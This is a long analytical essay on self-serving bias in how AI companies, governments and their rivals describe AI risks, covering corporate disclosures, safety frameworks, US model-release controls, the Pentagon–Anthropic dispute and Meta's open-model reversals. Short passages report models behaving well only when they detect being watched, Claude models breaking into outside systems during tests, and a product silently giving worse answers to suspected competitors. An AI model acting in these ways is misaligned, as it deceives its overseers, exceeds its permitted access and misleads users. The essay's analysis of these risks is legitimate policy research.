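The hypothesis of self-serving bias predicts companies' silence about concentrated power. It fits their near-silence about misalignment less well, because a company that wanted to justify keeping AI under its own control should be eager to discuss that risk. A company would also benefit from playing down the danger of its own models, but if both discussing misalignment and staying silent about it count as bias, neither is evidence of bias.

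Companies that have no AI power to gain provide a better test. Banks, shops and manufacturers would be among the losers if a few developers came to dominate the economy. The experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to concentrated power, so financial companies have good reason to warn their shareholders about it, but none of the 21 in the top 100 did. A wish to hold on to power could explain why Google didn't disclose the risk, but not why a bank like HSBC didn't. Some financial companies may have described their dependence on a few AI suppliers in words that the researchers did not count.

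A simpler explanation for both groups is that companies write about what could cost them money. The study counts PepsiCo and T-Mobile as acknowledging the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, but they warned about hackers using AI against them. Disney worried about whether copyright would protect work made with AI. Google and Microsoft did discuss attacks that their own models might assist, so the 35% figure combines companies that fear being attacked with companies that fear their own AI could be misused.

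Saeri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on corporate reporting. When companies can choose what to report, they report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm the public. Concentrated power does no financial harm to the company that acquires it, and an investor might see it as a reason to buy the shares. Misalignment had also done little financial damage to any company by the time these reports appeared. Ordinary self-interest therefore explains why companies left out both risks, even if nobody misjudged how likely they were.

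Public documents are also a poor guide to what a company's executives believe. A lawyer for a large technology company would surely advise against admitting that the company might become too powerful, because competition authorities would read it. Executives who privately worry about that risk could still sign a report that omits it, which would be strategic silence rather than bias.

One company in the sample of 200 acknowledged the danger of developers racing one another. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher and software company, warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. It was describing other vendors, as a company would if it saw recklessness mainly in its rivals. But one sentence from one company is very weak evidence of that bias, and some vendors may in fact be cutting corners.

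Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported both studies and reviewed their design, and some of the companies in the sample help to fund Saeri's group. The researchers state that these funders did not influence the data or the analysis. The findings are not flattering to the funders, and the data are public, so others can check the coding.

### The companies missing from the count

The most important developers are missing from the sample because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew it in December 2025. The researchers also left out model cards, in which developers report tests of individual models and often discuss misalignment. The figure of 15% therefore probably understates how much developers say about misalignment.

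Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, partly fills the gap. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The other developers could therefore have discussed such risks in their own investor documents but chose not to.

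A long risk disclosure can still leave out or play down important risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises it for saying little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Part of that criticism applies to any prospectus, since the purpose of the document is to inform investors about risks to their money.

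According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust was the best example of Anthropic accepting a limit on its own leaders. If Mowshowitz has read the terms correctly, that limit holds only while the founders or the staff support it. Investors need to know this because it affects the value of their votes, but whether the arrangement is dangerous for people who own no shares is a separate question.

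### The dangers in safety frameworks and laws

A safety framework sets out the dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. It should be more informative than an annual report because it deals with harm to the world. Of the developers named above that are missing from the company study, all except DeepSeek have published one. The comparison below uses the 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often.

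The table also includes two sets of public rules from the same year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The last row covers the law that Amodei proposed in June 2026.

| Document | Biological or similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Power concentration |
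|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Through the research threshold | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an early approach | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a capability that adds to other risks | Only as an example of a further risk |
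| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the AI acts without human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the five companies has set a threshold for the danger that its own leaders, or a government it supplies, could use a model to take power. The EU code comes closest to covering this danger. It requires developers to assess four other dangers in every case: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists concentration of power among the examples that developers should draw on when they look for further risks. A developer can consider the risk, decide that it does not apply to its model, and assess it no further.

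SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some seizures of power without mentioning them. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A gradual, bloodless seizure of power would fall outside every part of this definition. Even a model that helped its developer's chief executive seize power this way would not be evading control, because it would be doing what its developer wanted.

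Safety rules that cover only loss of control treat a model as safe as long as its developer controls it. This is sensible if the danger is a misaligned model, but such rules offer no protection against a person who orders the model to do harm.

Of the dangers companies test for, automated AI research is the most closely connected with concentrated power, because it could give one company a lasting lead. Developers that set a threshold for it usually call for stronger security against theft and more evidence that the model is not misaligned. These precautions are worthwhile because they protect the public from thieves and from the model, but they also protect the advantage of the people who already control the model.

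Reporting rules have a similar gap. Saeri and colleagues note that developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and that California requires reports of critical safety incidents and keeps the reports confidential. Confidential reports can help a regulator learn of an accident, but if senior managers misused a model to gain power, their own company would be responsible for telling the authorities.

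### Is concentrated power too hard to test?

There is an innocent explanation for all these blank cells. An AI company can measure how much a model's answers would help a novice make a pathogen, but the risk of concentrated power depends largely on who has the model. A model will get the same score on every test whether one person or a hundred million people can use it, so a framework built around testing models will tend to overlook the difference.

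OpenAI's 2025 framework makes this filter explicit. The company regularly tracks a risk only if it is measurable, plausible, severe and new, and its harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. An unbiased company could apply those criteria and still leave out concentrated power. Engineers naturally prefer problems they can measure. In one test described in the company study, a Microsoft team found that a voice model inferred sensitive personal attributes in 27% of trials. The rate fell to 0.4% after the team instructed the model not to do so. Nobody has a comparable procedure for measuring how much power a president could gain with a loyal model.

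The way these documents have treated misalignment also suggests that companies leave some risks out only temporarily. In an excerpt from its May 2024 framework, reproduced by Saeri and colleagues, Google conceded that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components", and the September 2025 edition included them. Companies could likewise add power concentration once researchers have worked out what to test.

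California's legislators also left the risk of concentrated power out of their AI law, though they would not have gained from an AI company's power. This is some further evidence against attributing the omission to developers' bias. Companies lobbied over the state's AI bills and may have influenced the law, but they did not write it.

The difficulty of testing explains only part of the pattern. Misalignment is also very hard to test, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of being watched, yet developers included it in their frameworks and admitted that their methods were immature. Parts of the risk of concentrated power can already be tested. PowerBench measures how often models refuse to help someone gain power, and auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties.

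Frameworks also include many commitments unrelated to model testing, such as who approves a release and how the company protects its model from theft. A developer could also commit to listing everyone with unrestricted access to its strongest model, recording what they ask it to do, and having someone outside management review the chief executive's use. It could do all of this without a new benchmark if it regarded its own leaders as a possible source of danger.

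Anthropic does regard them that way in its constitution for Claude. Its framework may omit this because it governs the model's dangerous capabilities, while the constitution governs the model's conduct. But the model would have to resist the same people who train it and write its constitution.

Developers may leave out concentrated power because they can't measure it. If so, they should adopt good tests and access rules, once these are available, about as quickly as they adopted tests for weapons, and outsiders could check whether they do. If the tests exist for years and the companies still don't use them, self-interest would be a better explanation than difficulty. It would still take private forecasts to show whether the leaders had misjudged the danger or preferred not to examine it.

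Requiring companies to disclose risks would produce evidence sooner. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, asks companies how they manage AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can complete the scheme's latest form without naming any risk it faces. They propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in AI. The expert panel rated general-purpose AI developers' responsibility for addressing concentrated power at 4.2 out of 5, so if the list were based on those ratings, Google or Anthropic could have to report on that risk.

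Disclosure has changed corporate behaviour before. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. Power is much harder to measure than emissions, and a developer could report that it sees no danger in its own power. But that judgement would be public, and people without a stake could examine the same evidence and say whether they agreed.

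## Governments that cite AI dangers when they take control of AI

A government can require a company to publish its view of a danger, but outsiders have much less power to make a government do the same. In 2026 the US government began deciding when developers could release the strongest AI models to the public, and it tried to bar one developer from federal business. It cited real dangers, but it exaggerated at least one and kept much of its reasoning secret.

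### Threat inflation and secret evidence

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. It can come from lying or from self-serving bias, since a greater danger justifies a bigger budget and wider powers.

The best-known modern example is the American case for invading Iraq. A classified intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It also recorded dissent. Energy Department experts, for example, doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The version published that month left out many of the doubts. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements, and it partly blamed groupthink among analysts.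 Many of the people who exaggerated the threat apparently believed in it.

Secrecy makes such errors hard to catch because the officials who hold the evidence may also gain powers from it. They can release the alarming parts and withhold the reassuring ones without saying anything false. Legislators with security clearances mostly see what the agencies choose to show them, and often can't discuss it in public. Showing the same material to people with no stake in the matter, the test proposed earlier for private information, requires the officials' permission.

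There are also good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company would help the next attacker, so a refusal to publish isn't evidence of exaggeration. Outsiders can also check claims about AI more easily than they could check claims about Iraq, because they can test many of the models themselves.

### What emergency powers do to democracies

Emergency powers let a leader act before courts and legislatures can object. Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; journal version 2021) and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They had put the increase at 59% in an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

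Both figures are relative. If, for example, 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, the increase would raise that to between 6 and 7 in a year with an emergency. Most democracies under an emergency would still not erode that year.

The harder problem is reverse causation. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, in which case the decline led to the emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a sick democracy and can also make it sicker. A war or a wave of terrorism could also cause both the emergency and the decline. Researchers can't assign emergencies at random, as they did with roles in the lawsuit studies. The nearest substitute would be to compare countries that declared an emergency with countries that faced a similar crisis and didn't, but 60 democracies don't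 provide many close matches.

If emergencies are dangerous only when would-be autocrats declare them, the danger depends on who holds office when a dangerous AI model appears. But if emergency powers are themselves harmful, even a well-meaning government should worry about taking them.

A country's institutions probably matter as well. Lührmann and Rooney applied their findings to an emergency Donald Trump declared in his first term. They thought American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's, partly because so many people resisted the declaration, but they still saw a real risk of decline.

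Emergency powers can last a long time. George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents were still renewing it more than twenty years later. Terrorism had not disappeared, so the renewals don't prove that the powers outlasted the danger. But the president decides each year whether the danger continues, and would lose the powers by deciding that it had ended.

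Governments can also expand their powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi relied on so many presidential orders in Jammu and Kashmir that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts formal emergencies would leave out much of this, as well as the American AI measures of 2026, which were far milder and relied on a voluntary scheme, export controls and purchasing rules. Lührmann and Rooney's percentages therefore don't apply to the American measures, though the worry about weak checks still does.

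### American control over new models

The danger that prompted the measures was real, and events after June supported the government's alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company deployed it for defensive security work and briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use it. That month it became the first model to beat UK AISI's small, weakly defended test network. During the summer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. By December, UK AISI had reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without help in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

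Even critics of the government accept much of its case. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the national security risks serious. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration had also been reluctant to regulate AI. Trump had campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's AI order, and he did. Before June he declined to sign a draft that would have let the government review models for 90 days before release. If officials had been inflating the threat to gain control of the industry, they would probably have started sooner.

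The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any power to require a licence. According to the legal forum Just Security, the president couldn't have required one without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

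On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government wanted to restrict use by foreigners, but the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government. The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July.

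OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's best products off the market, so the request was not much different from an order. The export controls lasted less than three weeks, but even after they ended, companies had reason to ask permission before a major release, though no law required it.

Critics on both sides of American politics warned of political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it opposes Trump on most issues. But the free-market James Madison Institute had warned in May, before the order, that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. The two organisations disagree about how much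 to regulate AI, so partisanship alone doesn't explain their shared fear.

The James Madison Institute also argued that the government could have taken a smaller step. A centre in the Commerce Department already tested models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part voluntarily since 2024. Developers could have agreed to hand over models with new capabilities a few weeks earlier, which would have given officials time to find vulnerabilities. But this would not have stopped a company that insisted on releasing a dangerous model, so the government could reasonably have wanted something stronger.

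Poor preparation may explain the June measures better than a desire for power. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He said that officials who had dismissed the risks had never hired the experts they now needed. Khan is not neutral, since he joined a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, but his account fits an administration that went within weeks from refusing to regulate to withdrawing two models. Even an unprepared government can gain lasting power, and it may overlook the dangers of that power because it never planned to have it.

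The government finished the testing framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules but most developers of open-source models had not. A small developer could therefore break a rule it had never seen. Conner (2026) lists other things the public doesn't know in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may also share them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

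Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found very little in them, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse, the list of "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the scheme.

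On 30 October the government refused to release any of its records on the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. They said that no part of any record could be released separately. For the framework, they cited exemptions covering classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal advice.

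Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because describing the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, and naming the partners could show hackers whom to attack. But it is hard to see how knowing which law gives the president this authority would help a hacker. Withholding that information mainly protects the government from people who might argue that no such law exists.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

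The government's best evidence for the June measures is still secret, but an earlier dispute produced a public record of what officials told one another. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set out that record in August 2026 in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when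 they wrote existing laws.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

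Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws.

Each side saw the other's power as the danger. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump wrote that he, not an "out-of-control" AI company, would decide the country's fate. Amodei had warned in January that democracies needed firm limits on their own use of AI to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic treated its own judgement as a suitable limit on the department, which treated the law as sufficient.

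Both fears have some basis. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can choose which lawful operations an army may carry out has real power over the state. Amodei said that the department, not private companies, made military decisions. But according to Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. As for the government, requiring it to act lawfully is a weak limit if the law is out of date, and voters can't object to surveillance they don't know about.

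The evidence did not support the department's most alarming claim. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed in court that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The company also cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. Its two restrictions were only contract terms. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

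Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a narrower worry remained that a model might refuse at the wrong moment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal in battle could get people killed, though anyone worried about coups would want a military model to be able to refuse an illegal order.

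Michael's emails are also evidence of whether officials believed their own warnings. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also casts doubt on the warnings, because using it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Lin concluded that officials did not fear sabotage and wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them.

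If Lin is right, the department's claim was mostly strategic misrepresentation. Officials who believed that a supplier might sabotage a military operation would be very unlikely to be close to signing a new contract with it, though they might still have sincerely distrusted Anthropic while wanting its product.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on the designation under the second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. The judges worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

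The appeals court's ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic was a threat, because judges give officials wide latitude on national security, especially in wartime. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes both phrases. An emergency can weaken outside checks even if it has little to do with the dispute.

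Politics may also have influenced the judges. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

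Anthropic also had a stake. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it was preparing to go public. Keeping the two restrictions at that price is good evidence that its leaders took the danger of government power seriously, though they may also have valued the company's reputation for principle. The restrictions limited only the customer, so keeping them is not evidence that the leaders took their own power equally seriously. The restrictions also protected mainly Americans. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

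### Human control, but by which humans?

By the end of 2026 the Chinese, American and British governments had all endorsed some form of human control over AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

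On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject.

A promise of human control, like safety rules that cover only loss of control, offers almost no protection against concentrated power. A party that used AI to monitor every citizen would still be keeping the promise. China's statement, as reported, does not specify whether the humans in control should be voters, judges, engineers or Communist Party leaders, and it places no limit on what they may do.

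The American version is more specific, but it seems inconsistent with the government's position in the dispute over Claude. Bessent's department had stopped using Anthropic's products in March, after the company refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare. By November he was describing an agreement with China that humans must take part in military decisions. The two positions are compatible if the Defense Department objected only to a company setting the limit. A human could also be "involved" just by approving a list of targets drawn up by AI. Either way, the government alone would decide what counted as enough involvement, and the agreement as Bessent described it would not limit surveillance.

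Britain's proposal comes closest to limiting the state because it includes independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Its effect depends on whether those duties cover ministries and intelligence agencies or only AI companies. If the police used AI to track protesters, an independent body would need the right to find out and to tell Parliament. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which may improve coordination but puts the head of the government in charge of examining the government's own choices. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had requested the bill in September.

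Self-serving bias could explain why governments talk more about AI escaping human control than about leaders abusing it. Diplomacy is an equally plausible explanation. China would not sign an agreement that limited the Communist Party's power, but a shared rule against handing military decisions to AI could still prevent a disaster. A government that took both dangers seriously could agree to such a rule with China and also accept stricter limits on its own use of AI, even if China did not.

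## When those left out exaggerate the danger of concentrated power

Companies and governments that are behind in AI also have a stake in which danger the world fears most. They benefit if regulators decide it is concentrated power, because regulators are then more likely to block mergers and make leading developers share their models, and less likely to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

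A company that can't build the best model gains if the leaders have to share theirs. A company that gives models away and earns its money from advertising, cloud computing or chips gains if governments see open models as a safeguard. Investors in small AI firms gain too, because many of those firms build on open models or pay the leaders for access.

Governments can have the same incentive. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international body for cooperation. At the time, American export controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies also dominate open models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one until two American releases in October 2026. The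 Communist Party doesn't apply Li's principle to its own power inside China, which suggests that it objects more to being excluded than to concentration itself.

Outsiders can sincerely believe their own exaggerated warnings. In the hypothetical choice between one AI project and several, skewing their probability estimates by about a ninth was enough to make them reject the safer option. Outsiders may also later gain power themselves. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google's lead, and critics now express much the same fear about OpenAI.

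### Meta's case for open models

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has both given away its best models and kept them closed. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favour of open-source AI, which he wrote would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also explained that Meta didn't make its money from selling access to models, so giving away its Llama models did not reduce its revenue.

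In the letter, Zuckerberg responded to the worry about misuse by saying he expected governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, to use the same models to keep criminals in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. The objection is serious because Zuckerberg's plan spreads the models widely but needs computing power to stay concentrated among trustworthy actors.

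A year later Meta was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On an earnings call in July 2025, an analyst asked whether pursuing superintelligence had changed Zuckerberg's view of open source (Meta, 2025). He said his thinking had not particularly changed and that Meta had never open-sourced everything. But he added that some models were now so large that sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and that superintelligence raised new safety concerns.

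In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, available at first only in Meta's own products and to a few selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). *Life After Llama* suggests that by offering partners access, Meta was also preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

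Zuckerberg returned to the dangers of concentrated power in August, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay appeared days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give itself a political argument for government support.

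On 12 October, Meta then announced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and kept them closed, selling access. Three days later it gave away a weaker one, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to Lambert, any company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the open model in its products.

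### What the reversals prove

Meta's release decisions closely matched its interests. It gave models away when selling them wasn't part of its business, closed them when it hoped to start selling them, and opened some again when it was still behind its competitors. But there are other explanations for what it did in April.

One possible reason Meta closed Muse Spark is that the new model was more dangerous. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that without safeguards the model would probably be "high risk" for chemical and biological harm. Some of the safeguards, such as watching for persistent misuse, work only while Meta runs the model itself. But an open model that Meta tested for comparison scored slightly better than Muse Spark on the obstacles to a biological attack (56% against 50%), though worse on the chemical ones (53% against 67%). Closing Muse Spark therefore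 did less to limit access to dangerous capabilities than the rating suggests.

*Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that companies should decide how open to make a model on the basis of demonstrated safety, not ideology. By that standard, Meta would have to show what changed between April and October to make an open release safe. Its answer is additional safety training, which Lambert thinks lowered the model's score on a standard capability index by about one point. Users of an open model can undo much of that training, so the answer is only partly convincing.

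Meta may also have had business reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Llama had received a middling reaction and that Muse Spark was a clean break from it. A company starting again might reasonably keep its first model closed. Meta also said in April that it hoped to open later versions, and it later did. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that open releases could resume because the new laboratory was up and running.

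None of these explanations requires Zuckerberg to have changed his mind about concentrated power. He expressed much the same fear in 2024 and 2026, though Meta's releases changed in between. The episode is therefore poor evidence of self-serving bias, and better evidence that the fear doesn't determine what Meta does when acting on it would be expensive.

Zuckerberg's remarks about safety are more revealing because some of them did not suit Meta when he made them. In 2024, when the company had no interest in warning about the dangers of open models, he said on a podcast that it might hold back a model if its abilities changed significantly. That remark is better evidence of sincere concern than his warning in July 2025, when Meta was about to close its own models.

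The essay also has a double standard on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe, and this principle helps a company that is behind. But Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open attaches conditions to the model's answers as well. Lambert writes that this makes it unclear whether other developers can safely train on them.

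Zuckerberg's remedy for concentrated power would make Meta larger. He argues that power will shift towards individuals if Meta's principles lead, and towards institutions if other laboratories lead. He also wants Meta, other developers and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to stop any one self-improving AI from overtaking everyone. He promises a private mode that even Meta cannot read, which would limit surveillance, but Meta would still control how its assistant behaves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

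### Open research and present harms

Andy Konwinski makes a more careful case for openness in his July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he does not want openness at all costs. He objects to a few companies deciding, in the name of safety, who may do research on the strongest systems. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski mainly objects that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

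He also argues that safety depends on correcting errors. In his view, medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so more researchers should be able to study advanced AI. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could work on the strongest models without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

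The argument about errors is strong when people survive the error. Airlines learned from crashes, but aviation also has strict licensing, and nobody could count on a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Konwinski's other precedent, the internet, supports his case less than he suggests, because its designers kept the foundations open and Google and Amazon still grew enormous on top of them. The commons is a better idea than that history implies. It would let independent scientists examine powerful models without releasing them to everyone, although somebody would still have to decide who gets access.

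Konwinski has several interests in the outcome. He co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for running open models, and Perplexity, a search company that relies partly on other companies' models. He also invests in start-ups and is helping to organise the commons, which is the only one of these interests the essay mentions.

Civil society groups often complain instead that fear of future AI distracts from what companies are doing now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They argue that extinction risk is convenient for AI companies to discuss, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding questions about discrimination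 or working conditions.

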